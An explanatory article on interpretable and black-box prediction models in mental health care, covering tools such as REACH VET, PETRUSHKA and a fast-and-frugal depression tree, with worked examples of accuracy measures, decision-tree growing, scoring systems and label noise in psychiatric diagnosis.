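# Interpretable and Black-Box Models in Clinical Mental Health AI

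## What are interpretable and black-box models, and what does mental health care use them for?

An interpretable model is a statistical or AI model whose workings a person can follow from input to output. A black-box model is too complex for a person to follow in this way, even with full access to it. Mental health services use both kinds to turn questionnaire answers, health records or written messages into a score, a probability or a ranked list. A clinician then uses that output to decide whom to assess, whom to call or what to prescribe.

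Experts wrote a few of these models by hand, but most are built from data. Boudreaux, Rundensteiner and colleagues (2021) describe the usual method in *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data*. Developers collect records of past patients, each with a set of features (pieces of information such as age, diagnoses or earlier emergency visits) and a known outcome, called the label. An algorithm then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Making a model that also works on new patients is harder, because an overly complex model can fit chance patterns in the original data that don't hold for other patients.

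### What services use the models for

Screening looks for people who may have an undiagnosed disorder. A standard instrument for depression is the PHQ-9, a nine-item questionnaire that patients fill in themselves. Each answer scores 0 to 3 points, for a total of 0 to 27. A service can offer a fuller assessment to anyone whose total reaches a chosen threshold. The PHQ-9 is a model because it uses a fixed rule to turn features, here the answers, into a score. It is about as readable as a model can be, though few people would call it AI.

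Suicide-risk flags apply to people already in care. The Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US military veterans, runs a flagging programme called REACH VET. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* (Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris, 2025) describes how it works. Once a month, a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, estimates each patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days. It uses about 60 features covering earlier suicidal behaviour, diagnoses, prescriptions and use of services. The programme flags the top 0.1% of patients, about 6,800 a month in 2021, for extra outreach. An evaluation cited in the paper linked the programme to a 5% fall in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, but found no effect on deaths by suicide.

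A second version in 2025 added military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and dropped race and ethnicity, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025). The type of model also changed. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes 650 predictors and ensemble methods, which combine the outputs of many smaller models. Unlike a model with 60 weights, an ensemble of that size has no list of weights that a person could read through.

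Prognosis means predicting the course of an illness already known to a service. Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, used seven years of records on 17,122 patients in Birmingham, England, to predict crises such as emergency assessments and hospital admissions. Their model scores each patient's risk of a new crisis within 28 days and updates the score every week. It is an XGBoost ensemble, a long series of decision trees (sequences of yes-or-no questions) in which each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. In a six-month study, four community teams received a list of their 25 highest-scoring patients every fortnight. Patel, Oram and colleagues (2022), in *Derivation and Validation of the Management and Supervision Tool (MaST)*, describe a simpler tool used elsewhere in Britain's National Health Service.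 It calculates a 28-day crisis score from a list of weighted predictors, with some of the weights taken from earlier literature.

PETRUSHKA, a web tool from the University of Oxford, helps with treatment choice by ranking antidepressants for an individual patient. *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One model, trained on data from 187,757 English patients who took fluoxetine, a common antidepressant, predicts how severe the patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on that drug. Another model, built on 130 randomised trials with about 40,000 participants, estimates how much better or worse each alternative would do, and the tool adds the two figures together. It estimates dropout and side effects in a similar way. The patient then picks the side effects that would bother them most, and efficacy,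 dropout and side effects each carry a third of the weight in the final ranking. The fluoxetine step uses neural networks, while the side-effect step relies largely on logistic regression, so the tool is part black box and part interpretable.

A clinician and patient take about three minutes to go through PETRUSHKA, a digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment (University of Oxford, *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes*, 2026). In a trial in Brazil, Canada and the UK, 17% of patients who used it had stopped their antidepressant by eight weeks, compared with 27% of those receiving usual care. The trial was not double-blind, and only about half the participants supplied symptom scores at 24 weeks. An interpretable tool for a related decision is at a much earlier stage. Mulsant, Kim and colleagues (*Precision medicine for depression*,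 2026) fitted a decision tree to data from 1,307 veterans whose depression had not responded after four weeks of treatment. The tree used four characteristics to separate patients with a 40% chance of responding by week 12 from those with an 11% chance. Nobody has yet validated it on other patients.

Other models analyse text or speech. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a system that searches chat messages sent to a national telehealth provider for signs of suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence. A keyword filter picks out candidate messages, a logistic regression scores them, and a crisis specialist reviews the ones it flags. The median wait for a specialist fell from 9 hours to between 8 and 13 minutes. This system does not use a deep model, but many newer text models are deep, as are models that analyse recorded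 speech. Deep models are neural networks with many layers that learn their own features from raw data.

### Following a model from input to output

*Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health* (Holm, 2024) contrasts a linear function of one or two variables with a deep neural network. Anyone can understand how the linear function produces its prediction. The neural network may well be more accurate, but people cannot explain how it gets from a patient's data to its output. Boudreaux and colleagues class regressions and decision trees as interpretable, but not support vector machines, which separate cases from non-cases with a boundary in an abstract space of many dimensions.

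Whether a model is interpretable does not depend on whether it is public. A nine-item scoring system that a company keeps secret is still interpretable to anyone who obtains it. A deep network can remain impossible for readers to understand even when its developer publishes every parameter.

Developers often supply a post hoc explanation for a black-box model's output, using a separate method after they have built the model. The method usually ranks the features by how much they seem to have mattered, as the widely used SHAP and LIME do. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually computed. Because a second algorithm produces the explanation, it may not be faithful.

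The preference for interpretable models is older than deep learning. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) describes DIAGNO-II, an early program for psychiatric diagnosis. Its developers compared decision trees with two statistical methods and found no clear difference in performance. They chose the trees, which matched what clinicians knew and, the developers assumed, how clinicians rule diagnoses in and out.

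### Two tests for an understandable model

Joyce and colleagues want to replace the vague word "explainable" with something a reader can check. They split a model into two stages. First, a function f converts the inputs x, such as a patient's age and score on a memory test, into f(x), the form the model works with, which they call the feature space. A second function g then turns f(x) into the output y, so y = g(f(x)).

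A model passes their test for transparency if its inputs, x, and feature space, f(x), are close to how people already understand the same information, or if the relationships between the inputs have a clinical meaning. The simplest case is f(x) = x, which leaves the inputs unchanged. A formula such as f(x) = Age + TestScore² also passes, because a developer can write it down and explain why it makes sense. A more complicated f can pass if it places clinically similar patients close together. A younger and an older person with equally low scores may belong to different clinical groups, and if f separates them, the developer has to be able to show why.

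Interpretability concerns g. A model is interpretable if it meets any one of three conditions: someone can state its computation, so that the output makes sense as a transformation of the inputs; its parameters have a clinical meaning; or its presentation lets a user explore how the output changes with the inputs.

Logistic regression meets all of them. Take an invented model for the risk of a crisis next month, with two features that count 1 for yes and 0 for no:

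f(x) = −4 + 1.1 × (crisis in the past year) + 0.7 × (missed last appointment)

g(f(x)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f(x)))

The first line gives the logarithm of the odds, and the second converts it into a probability. A patient with neither feature has f(x) = −4 and a risk of 1.8%. A patient with both has f(x) = −2.2 and a risk of 10%. Each weight can also be interpreted separately. Since e^1.1 is about 3, a recent crisis roughly triples the odds, regardless of the appointment feature.

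Deep networks are the harder case. Joyce and colleagues discuss a 2021 study in which Kalmady and colleagues tried to recognise obsessive-compulsive disorder from functional MRI, a scan that tracks activity across the brain. Two of the study's designs fed the scan data directly into convolutional layers, which learn their own patterns from the image. Joyce and colleagues judge that these designs fail the tests of both transparency and interpretability, because neither the learned patterns nor the steps that follow correspond to anything a clinician could name. A third design first ran a separate classifier on each anatomical region. This gave each region a value that rose with its probability of being pathological, and a clinician can read a high value as "this region looks abnormal" without knowing how the classifier produced it. That design passes the transparency test and, as its developers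 presented the results, the interpretability test too.

The condition about presentation is loose. A user can learn how a model behaves from a good interactive display without being able to follow how it computes its output. A model could therefore be interpretable by Joyce and colleagues' standard and still be a black box in the ordinary sense.

The term "explainable" is even less clearly defined. Joyce and colleagues reviewed 15 original studies of explainable AI in mental health, published between 2018 and April 2022. Four defined the term, three partly defined it and eight did not define it at all. Ten deferred to the technique they had used, so "explainable" meant little more than that they had run a feature-importance method. Six made a full attempt to evaluate how people might use the explanations. Authors also disagree about what the techniques do. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Methods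 and Omics for Mental Illness Diagnosis* credits explainable AI with revealing "internal decision processes", whereas Joyce and colleagues describe post hoc techniques as a second algorithm running in parallel with the first. A model described as explainable may be a regression or a neural network with a chart added to explain it.

### Measuring how well a model predicts

Any model, interpretable or black-box, has to be right often enough to be worth using, and "accuracy" can mean several things. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 100 of them have depression. A screening model flags 80 of those 100, along with 90 of the 900 who are not depressed.

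The model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 810 out of 900, or 90%. A clinician looking at a flagged patient also needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are true cases. The model flagged 170 people and 80 of them are depressed, so the PPV is 47%.

PPV depends heavily on how common the condition is. If the same model is used in a population where only 10 people in 1,000 are depressed, it flags 8 of them along with 99 others, and the PPV falls to 7%. Low prevalence also limits the PPV of the Birmingham crisis model. Garriga and colleagues report a sensitivity of 58% at a specificity of 85%, with a crisis following about 4% of the time. Per 1,000 predictions, that means 23 correct flags and 144 false ones, so about one flag in seven is correct.

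Suicide is far rarer. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET* found a PPV of 0.05% for death by suicide, or about 5 deaths for every 10,000 flags, and the model missed 98.1% of the deaths. This makes it useless for forecasting whether any one patient will die by suicide. But the programme flags only one patient in a thousand, so random flags would have caught about 0.1% of deaths. The model caught 1.9%, about nineteen times as many.

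All these figures change when a service moves the threshold for a flag, but the AUC (area under the curve) stays the same. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The clinic's 100 cases and 900 non-cases can be paired in 90,000 ways, and an AUC of 0.90 means the depressed person has the higher score in 81,000 of those pairs. The Birmingham model's AUC was 0.80.

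A model can rank patients well and still give inaccurate probabilities. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates later observed. If the clinic's model gives 60 people a risk of about 50%, about 30 of them should turn out to be depressed. If only 15 do, the model overestimates their risk. The AUC does not reveal this error because it depends only on the order of patients, which would stay the same if every predicted risk were halved.

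### Where psychiatric labels come from

These measures all compare the model's output with a label, and in psychiatry the label is itself uncertain. Holm points out that no blood test can settle whether someone has depression. Clinicians diagnose it by judging what patients report, and Holm cites an estimate that general practitioners get the diagnosis wrong in about half of cases.

Specialists do better, but how much better depends on the disorder. Before the American Psychiatric Association published the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, it tested the new criteria at eleven academic centres in the United States and Canada. Two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions, using their usual approach and without knowing any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports their agreement as kappa, which corrects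 for agreement by chance. If two clinicians each diagnose a disorder in 10% of patients at random, they will agree on 82% of patients, mostly that the patient doesn't have it. Kappa is the fraction of the remaining 18 percentage points that their actual agreement covers. Agreement on 91% of patients covers 9 of those 18 points, which gives a kappa of 0.5.

| Diagnosis in adults | Pooled kappa | Kappa at individual sites |
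|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.42 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

Clinicians agree least on depression and anxiety, the disorders that screening tools most often target. One reason is that disorders overlap. If a traumatised patient is also depressed, anxious and drinking heavily, one clinician may record four diagnoses while another records only PTSD because it seems to explain everything, so they agree only on the PTSD. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published alongside the results, adds that the criteria for depression cover people ranging from the gravely disabled to many who never seek treatment.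 It also notes that the clinicians had to decide after a single interview, with little information from anyone else.

Some of the disagreement comes from how interviews are conducted. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* found kappas of 0.77 for major depression and 0.71 for generalised anxiety when interviewers followed a fixed, computer-assisted script. A script makes clinicians more consistent, but their agreement does not show that a diagnostic category corresponds to a single illness. Models in routine care mostly learn from routine diagnoses rather than from scripted interviews.

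Developers call this kind of error or chance in the outcomes label noise. It affects training, because the model learns from some wrong answers, and testing, because a correct prediction counts as a mistake whenever the recorded diagnosis is wrong. Predicting events instead of diagnoses avoids some of this problem, but events can go unrecorded. In the Birmingham data, a crisis means that a patient urgently needed crisis services and the hospital recorded it, so someone who had a crisis at home and contacted nobody is not counted. Side effects were recorded even less well. Ostinelli and colleagues found the records in English primary care so poor that they left them out and used only the trial data.

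## How do decision trees and other interpretable models work, and what do they leave out?

A decision tree sorts patients with a sequence of yes-or-no questions, and each answer determines the next question. The sequence ends at a leaf, and all patients who reach the same leaf receive the same prediction. Experts can write the questions, but usually an algorithm chooses them using the records of past patients.

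### How an algorithm grows a tree

A hypothetical clinic has records on 200 patients, 60 of whom turned out to be depressed. Each patient answered two questions, one about losing interest in things and one about sleeping badly.

| Answers | Patients | Depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Lost interest, sleeps badly | 50 | 40 |
| Lost interest, sleeps well | 30 | 8 |
| Kept interest, sleeps badly | 50 | 8 |
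| Kept interest, sleeps well | 70 | 4 |

The algorithm starts with all 200 patients in one group and searches for the question that best separates the depressed from the rest. CART (classification and regression trees), the standard method since the 1980s, usually scores each group by its Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of the group with depression. Impurity is 0 if everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 if the group is evenly mixed. The impurity of the full group of 200 is 0.42.

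Splitting on lost interest produces a group of 80 people, 60% of whom are depressed, and a group of 120, 10% of whom are. The groups' impurities are 0.48 and 0.18, and their average, weighted by group size, is 0.30. Splitting on sleep gives a higher average, 0.36, so lost interest becomes the first question.

The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. The sleep question lowers impurity from 0.48 to 0.35 among the 80 patients who lost interest, but only from 0.180 to 0.175 among the other 120. For a feature such as age, the algorithm also chooses a cut-off by trying each possible one.

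Without a limit, the algorithm would keep splitting until nearly every leaf held only one kind of patient. By then it would be fitting chance patterns. Developers can set a stopping rule, such as a minimum number of patients per leaf, or grow a large tree and prune it afterwards. CART prunes by scoring each tree on its number of errors plus a penalty for every leaf, then keeping the tree with the lowest score.

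Suppose each leaf predicts whatever is true of most of its patients, and the penalty is five errors per leaf. The full tree has four leaves and makes 30 errors, for a total of 50. Removing the sleep question for patients who kept their interest leaves three leaves and lowers the total to 45. The errors stay at 30 because both of the merged leaves predicted "not depressed". Removing the other sleep question as well raises the errors to 44 and the total to 54, so the three-leaf tree has the lowest total. In practice, developers choose the penalty by checking which value works best on patients held back from training.

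The finished tree flags the 50 patients who have lost interest and sleep badly. Of these, 40 are depressed, and the tree misses another 20 cases. If the clinic wants to miss fewer, it can also flag the patients in the leaf where 27% are depressed. The tree then catches 48 of the 60 cases, but false alarms rise from 10 to 32.

CART is greedy, meaning that it picks the best question at each step without looking ahead. It can therefore miss two features that matter only in combination. For instance, sleeping very little without feeling tired is a sign of mania, though neither short sleep nor a lack of tiredness is strong evidence of it alone. Newer algorithms for optimised sparse trees, such as GOSDT, search all the trees they could build from the same features for the one with the lowest total of errors and leaf penalties. To avoid checking every tree, they calculate the lowest total that any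 tree starting with the same questions could reach. If they have already found a tree with a lower total, they discard all the trees with that start.

A completed search guarantees that no other tree has a lower total on the training data, but the search can take a very long time when there are many features or possible cut-offs. The guarantee doesn't extend to new patients, and the search doesn't correct wrong labels.

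### A four-question tree for depression

Jenny, Pachur and colleagues (2013), in *Simple rules for detecting depression*, built a fast-and-frugal tree that a school or general practice could use without a computer. In this kind of tree, at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. The data came from 1,382 women aged 18 to 25 who had filled in the Beck Depression Inventory, a questionnaire with 21 items worth 0 to 3 points each. The researchers counted a total above 17 as depressed mood, and 50 women scored that high.

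They first turned every item into a yes or no, with any answer above 0 points counting as yes. They selected the five items that correlated best with depressed mood and ranked them by how reliably a single answer predicted it. Because so few women were depressed, "no" was always the more reliable answer. Of the women who answered no to the item on crying, 99.6% did not have depressed mood. The most accurate tree used four questions, in this order:

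1. Are you crying more than usual?
2. Are you disappointed in yourself?
3. Are you discouraged about the future?
4. Do you feel like a failure?

The screening ends at the first "no", and only a woman who answers "yes" to all four questions is flagged. For most women, it ends after the first question.

Jenny and colleagues compared the tree with a logistic regression and with a simple score that gives one point for each yes. Both used the same four items and a fifth, losing interest in other people. The score flagged anyone with at least four points, and the regression flagged anyone with a predicted probability above 50%. The researchers then tested all three on answers from about 18 months later, when 26 of 1,392 women had depressed mood. Their published rates work out at roughly these numbers:

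| Model | Cases caught, out of 26 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Four-question tree | 12 | 5 |
| Logistic regression | 15 | 22 |
| One point per yes | 20 | 8 |

The tree classified 98.6% of women correctly, only slightly more than the 98.1% that flagging nobody would have classified correctly. It missed more than half of the cases, and on the first survey, which was used to build it, it had missed more than three-quarters.

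That results from where Jenny and colleagues put the exits. They also tried reversing the exits. Judging from their figures, this version caught nearly all the cases but flagged about a quarter of the other women. It told the two groups apart about as well as the original. A service that cares most about missed cases could use the reversed version and follow it with a proper assessment.

The simple score did best, which is common when there are few cases to learn from. The regression had to estimate a separate weight for each item from 50 cases, and its sensitivity fell from 69% on the first survey to 57% on the second. But the second survey had only 26 cases, so the plausible range for the tree's sensitivity is wide, from 28% to 64%. Almost all the women in the second survey had also taken the first, so this was not an external validation. The outcome was also the total score on a questionnaire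 that included the items the models used, not a clinician's diagnosis.

### Weights, points and curves

A tree stops as soon as it reaches a decision. Logistic regression uses every answer. Jenny and colleagues' version calculates the logarithm of the odds of depressed mood as:

−8.82 + 3.81 × crying + 2.26 × disappointment + 1.77 × discouragement + 1.49 × failure + 3.05 × lost interest in others

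Each item counts 1 for yes and 0 for no. A yes on crying multiplies the odds by e^3.81, or about 45, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 13 to 150. The weights are easy to read, but they don't measure how much each symptom matters in itself, because each weight also depends on which other items are in the model. Disappointment and feeling like a failure often occur together, so if the researchers had dropped one, the weight on the other would probably have risen.

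Four invented women show how the three models differ:

| Yes answers | Tree | One point per yes | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crying, disappointment, discouragement, failure | Flag | 4, flag | 62%, flag |
| Everything except crying | No flag, after question 1 | 4, flag | 44%, no flag |
| Crying, disappointment, lost interest | No flag, after question 3 | 3, no flag | 57%, flag |
| None | No flag, after question 1 | 0, no flag | Under 0.1%, no flag |

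For the second woman, the regression adds 2.26, 1.77, 1.49 and 3.05 to −8.82 and gets −0.25, which converts to a probability of 44%, just under the threshold. The tree gives her the same result as the woman with no symptoms.

The one-point-per-yes model is the simplest kind of scoring system. Most scoring systems give more points to some answers than to others, and developers traditionally set the points by rounding the weights of a regression. Rounding can badly distort the model. If three features have weights of 0.4 and a fourth has a weight of 1.6, rounding gives 0, 0, 0 and 2. The first three features no longer affect the score, even though having all three added 1.2 to a patient's log-odds in the original regression.

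A generalised additive model (GAM) goes the other way and keeps more detail than a regression. It replaces each weight with a curve:

log-odds = constant + f₁(sleep) + f₂(loss of interest) + …

Suppose the constant is −2. The sleep curve might add 0.9 for a patient who sleeps four hours a night, subtract 0.4 for one who sleeps seven and a half, and add 0.7 for one who sleeps eleven. A logistic regression with one weight for hours of sleep can't raise the risk for both short and long sleep, because its line has to keep rising or keep falling. The curve for loss of interest might add 0.2 for "several days" and 1.6 for "nearly every day". A patient who sleeps four hours and has lost interest nearly every day gets −2 + 0.9 + 1.6 = 0.5, a risk of 62%. One who sleeps seven and a half hours and has lost interest on several days gets −2 − 0.4 + 0.2 = −2.2, a risk of 10%.

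A generalized additive model (GAM) has a curve for each feature, and a clinician can read off how much the patient's value contributes on each curve and add up the results. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The main limitation of a GAM is that the curve for one feature stays the same whatever the values of the others. If short sleep means something different in patients who aren't tired, the developer has to add a term for that pair of features. A decision tree can handle such combinations without an added term, because a question about tiredness can follow one about sleep.

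### An adult ADHD scale built by RiskSLIM

RiskSLIM, short for risk-calibrated supersparse linear integer model, avoids the rounding problem by searching directly for the best whole-number points. It minimises

average logistic loss + C × (number of features used)

over all the whole-number points within a range that the developer sets. The logistic loss is low if the model gave a high probability to what actually happened, and it grows quickly if the model was confident and wrong. The constant C sets how much accuracy an extra question has to bring to earn its place. The algorithm also reports how far its answer could be from the best possible one.

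Ustun, Adler and colleagues (2017) used this method to build the World Health Organization's screening scale for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults. The scale follows the DSM-5 criteria and has six questions, which cover trouble concentrating when someone is speaking to you, leaving your seat in meetings, difficulty relaxing, finishing other people's sentences, putting things off until the last minute and relying on others to keep your life in order. People answer on a five-step range from "never" to "very often", and each answer adds points to a total.

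| | General population | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Share with ADHD | 8.2% | 57.7% |
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 91.9% |
| Specificity | 96.0% | 74.0% |
| PPV | 67.3% | 82.8% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Among 1,000 adults in the general population, 82 have ADHD. The scale flags 75 of them along with 37 people who don't have it. Among 1,000 people at the clinic, it flags 530 of the 577 with ADHD and 110 of the 423 without.

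The scale's PPV is higher at the clinic only because most patients there have ADHD. The scale works less well there, wrongly flagging 26% of people without ADHD, compared with 4% in the general population. With the clinic's specificity, the PPV in the general population would be about 24%.

The drop in specificity has two likely causes. People at a specialist clinic who turn out not to have ADHD often have something else that makes it hard to concentrate or relax, and *Validation of a criterion-based screening and triage pathway for adult ADHD* notes that self-rating scales in general are poor at separating ADHD from other psychiatric conditions. Ustun and colleagues also chose the questions using the general-population samples, so the results from those samples may be somewhat inflated.

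Optimised points can overfit too. An older version of the scale has six different questions, written for the DSM-IV, the previous edition of the diagnostic manual. In 2018 the scale's developers told users how to apply RiskSLIM scoring to those questions to estimate who met the newer DSM-5 criteria. Ronald Kessler, one of the developers, withdrew that advice in a 2023 memo, *DSM-5 scoring of the DSM-IV ASRS screening questions*. The instructions had reversed the scoring of two items, so anyone who followed them got wrong answers. The method had also overfitted the data and substantially overestimated how many people had ADHD. Kessler recommended returning to the original DSM-IV scoring rules. The memo concerns only the older questions and doesn't withdraw the 2017 scale, but it shows that users can miss errors even in a short list of whole-number points.

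Users of the 2017 scale don't always score it as its developers did. Adler and Kessler, in *ASRS DSM-5*, offer it under licence from New York University with "proprietary scoring rules". *Listening habits and subjective effects of background music in young adults*, which used a French version, scored every question from 0 to 4 and counted a total of 12 or more out of 24 as positive. It also notes that other researchers have recommended different thresholds for different groups. The 2017 accuracy figures are for a specific set of points and a specific threshold, so they may not hold if either changes.

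### Do trees match the way clinicians reason?

The belief that trees suit clinicians goes back at least to the DIAGNO programs, which diagnosed psychiatric patients from ratings of their symptoms. Spitzer and Endicott, who developed the programs, describe the tree in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry* (1975) as similar to the way clinicians reach a differential diagnosis, with each answer ruling out one or more disorders.

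In 1972, Fleiss, Spitzer and colleagues compared DIAGNO's decision tree with two statistical methods. A Bayesian method calculated the probability of each diagnosis from the patient's symptoms, and a discriminant function measured how far the patient's scores were from those of each diagnostic group. Both were fitted to data from patients whose diagnoses were already known. On similar patients, the tree agreed with clinicians about as often as the statistical methods did. According to Spitzer and Endicott, it did better than both on a sample from a new population.

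This is a point in favour of DIAGNO, although Spitzer was comparing his own program with its competitors. It is weak evidence about the trees that algorithms grow today, because Spitzer and Endicott wrote their rules from clinical knowledge and needed no training data that the tree could overfit. A CART tree is fitted to a sample and can overfit it, as the statistical methods can.

Other results for the DIAGNO programs were mixed. *DIAGNO II* reports that, for 100 patients, the second program agreed with clinicians as closely as clinicians agreed with each other. The third version and a patient's therapist gave the same diagnosis in 65 of 100 cases, according to *Can the Computer Assist Clinicians in Psychiatric Diagnosis?* (1974). In *Computer diagnosis in psychiatry*, which used records from interviews by Italian psychiatrists, DIAGNO agreed with the clinician 45% to 55% of the time and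 a Bayesian method 40% to 70%. Low agreement between clinicians limits how high these figures could go.

Even if clinicians and a tree agreed on a diagnosis, that wouldn't show that clinicians reason like a tree, since two very different procedures can give the same answer. Jenny and colleagues cite studies in which the decisions of medical and mental health experts fitted a fast-and-frugal tree. They also cite evidence that practitioners have difficulty remembering all the criteria for major depression, so practitioners are unlikely to routinely work through the full list in their heads.

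Clinicians can also recognise a disorder by how closely the patient resembles a typical case, or prototype. If the overall resemblance is close enough, the patient gets the diagnosis even if one usual feature is missing. A clinician who records only PTSD for a traumatised patient who is also depressed and anxious may be judging this way. A tree that checked each disorder's criteria separately would record all three.

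DIAGNO relied on this kind of judgement. Its inputs included clinicians' ratings of "Speech Disorganization" and "Inappropriate-Bizarre Appearance or Behavior", so a clinician first had to watch and listen to the patient and decide how unusual the behaviour was. The tree only combined the ratings into a diagnosis. Clinicians can easily check its rules, which is a good reason to use a tree, but the claim that it reproduces clinical thinking has much weaker support.

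### What the depression tree leaves out

Jenny and colleagues' tree is simple enough to show exactly where information disappears.

The first thing the tree leaves out is severity. On the questionnaire, "I am disappointed in myself" earns 1 point and "I hate myself" earns 3, but the tree counts both as yes. If a woman chooses the mildest symptomatic answer to all four of the tree's questions and reports no loss of interest, she has 4 points from those five items and the tree flags her. If another woman isn't crying more than usual but chooses the most severe answer to the other three questions and to the item on lost interest, she has 12 points, yet the tree rules her out at the first question. She needs only 6 more points from the remaining 16 items to count as having depressed mood on the questionnaire, while the first woman needs 14.

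Jenny and colleagues also used the yes-or-no answers in the regression and the simple score, so both lost the same detail. A GAM avoids this loss if it receives the original four-level answers, because its curve can assign a different value to each level. A scoring system that gives points for each level can also avoid it.

The older ADHD scale was corrected in this way. Its original rule gave one point for each answer above a threshold and counted four points out of six as positive. Harvard Medical School's *ASRS v1.1 Scoring update* (2024) explains that this rule was meant to be easy to use in primary care but produced high and inconsistent estimates of how common ADHD is. The update recommends scoring each answer from 0 to 4 and counting a total of 14 or more as positive, with four bands from "low negative" to "high positive". Someone who answers "often" to four questions and "never" to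 the other two screened positive under the old rule but scores 12 under the new one, which is in the "high negative" band. The new rule still has a cut-off, but a clinician can see that this person is close to it.

The tree also doesn't let one answer make up for another. A single no on crying outweighs every other symptom, as it did for the second woman in the table above. This limitation is specific to trees. Regressions, scoring systems and GAMs add up evidence across items, so a strong answer on one can compensate for a weak answer on another. A larger tree can approximate this with more questions on each branch, but it needs many more leaves.

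More seriously, the wording of the first question misses women who would have chosen the highest-scoring answer on the original crying item, which is for people who used to be able to cry but now can't, even though they want to. In Jenny and colleagues' data, that answer counted as a yes. But a woman in this state who is asked whether she is crying more than usual will truthfully say no, and the screening will end there. Using a different model would not fix this, because the mistake happened when the item was shortened into a question.

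The questions also leave out change over time and context. They cover the past week, so a woman who is slowly recovering can give the same answers as one who is getting worse. A woman who has cried every day since her father's funeral answers yes to the first question, and so does a woman who can't say why she is crying. A GAM or a deep network given only these answers would miss the same information. An interpretable model can include such information if someone records it as a feature, such as the change in a patient's score since the last visit, but it can't easily use the parts of a clinical story that nobody has turned into features.

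Finally, a small change in the data can change the tree. Feeling like a failure became the fourth question because a "no" on that item was right 98.6% of the time, compared with 98.4% for lost interest in others. In this sample, that gap is about three women. If a few women had answered differently, the fourth question could have been about lost interest. The first woman in the table, who answered yes to all four questions but had not lost interest in others, would then have gone from flagged to not flagged.

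Trees grown by CART are even more fragile, because a different first question changes the groups for every question below it. Regressions and GAMs usually shift more gradually when the data change. Their weights or curves can still change considerably when two features carry similar information, but their predictions often stay much the same. Developers can stabilise trees by averaging the predictions of hundreds grown on slightly different samples, but the resulting ensemble is too large for anyone to read.

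### When an interpretable model becomes too large to read

A tree three questions deep has at most eight leaves, while one ten questions deep can have 1,024. A clinician can still follow one patient's path through ten answers, but can't take in the whole tree or notice that two distant branches give similar patients different predictions.

How easy a tree is to understand depends on the complexity of its questions as well as the number of leaves. Spitzer and Endicott printed part of the first DIAGNO program to show how complex a tree can be. Its test for psychosis is a single true-or-false question that combines nine comparisons of symptom scores with "and" and "or". One part is true if three of the scores add up to more than 7. Another requires a social isolation score above 7 and an alcohol abuse score below 5. The program's steps are numbered up to at least 36. Every step is explicit,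 and a patient person could work through them all by hand, but few clinicians could predict what the program would do.

Regressions with many terms have a similar problem. A clinician can look up any of the 60 or so weights in the original REACH VET model, but can't add up 60 terms mentally. When many features overlap, such as several diagnoses and the drugs prescribed for them, the individual weights also become hard to interpret.

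One remedy is to arrange a large model in layers that clinicians already know. Kelly, Jensen and colleagues, in *An Interpretable Model With Probabilistic Integrated Scoring for Mental Health Treatment Prediction*, did this with 91 features from patients of a Danish online therapy service, including answers to the PHQ-9 and to questionnaires on anxiety, panic and phobias. The model first combines the answers into questionnaire scores, then uses the scores to calculate probabilities for four treatments, one each for depression, panic, social phobia and specific phobia. A clinician can start with the few scores behind a prediction and look at individual questions only if a score seems odd.

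The model also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Kelly and colleagues used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same patient through the model many times and switches off a random set of weights on each run. The average result is the predicted probability, and the spread measures the uncertainty. For example, two patients could both average 55% for depression treatment, but one patient's results might fall mostly between 50% and 60% while the other's range from 20% to 90%. If the spreads for depression and panic overlap, the clinician knows that the model hasn't clearly separated the two.

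The researchers trained the model on 801 patients and tested it on 267 others from the same service. It correctly identified 79% of patients on average across the four treatments, compared with 25% for random guessing. The AUC ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. The correct answer was the treatment that the service's psychologists had chosen. They had interviewed the patient and read the questionnaire answers given to the model, plus free text that it did not receive. The results therefore measure how well the model reproduces the psychologists' choices, not whether patients got better on the treatments it would have picked.

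## Do black-box models predict better from health records and questionnaires?

Researchers have to train a black-box model and an interpretable one on the same patients, then test both on the same new patients, to measure what the black-box model gains. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) did this with records of 25.8 million outpatient visits by 3.1 million people in seven US health systems. About 15.2 million visits were to mental health specialists, and the rest were to general medical providers who recorded a mental health diagnosis. For each visit, the models estimated the patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 or 90 days and of dying by suicide within 90 days.

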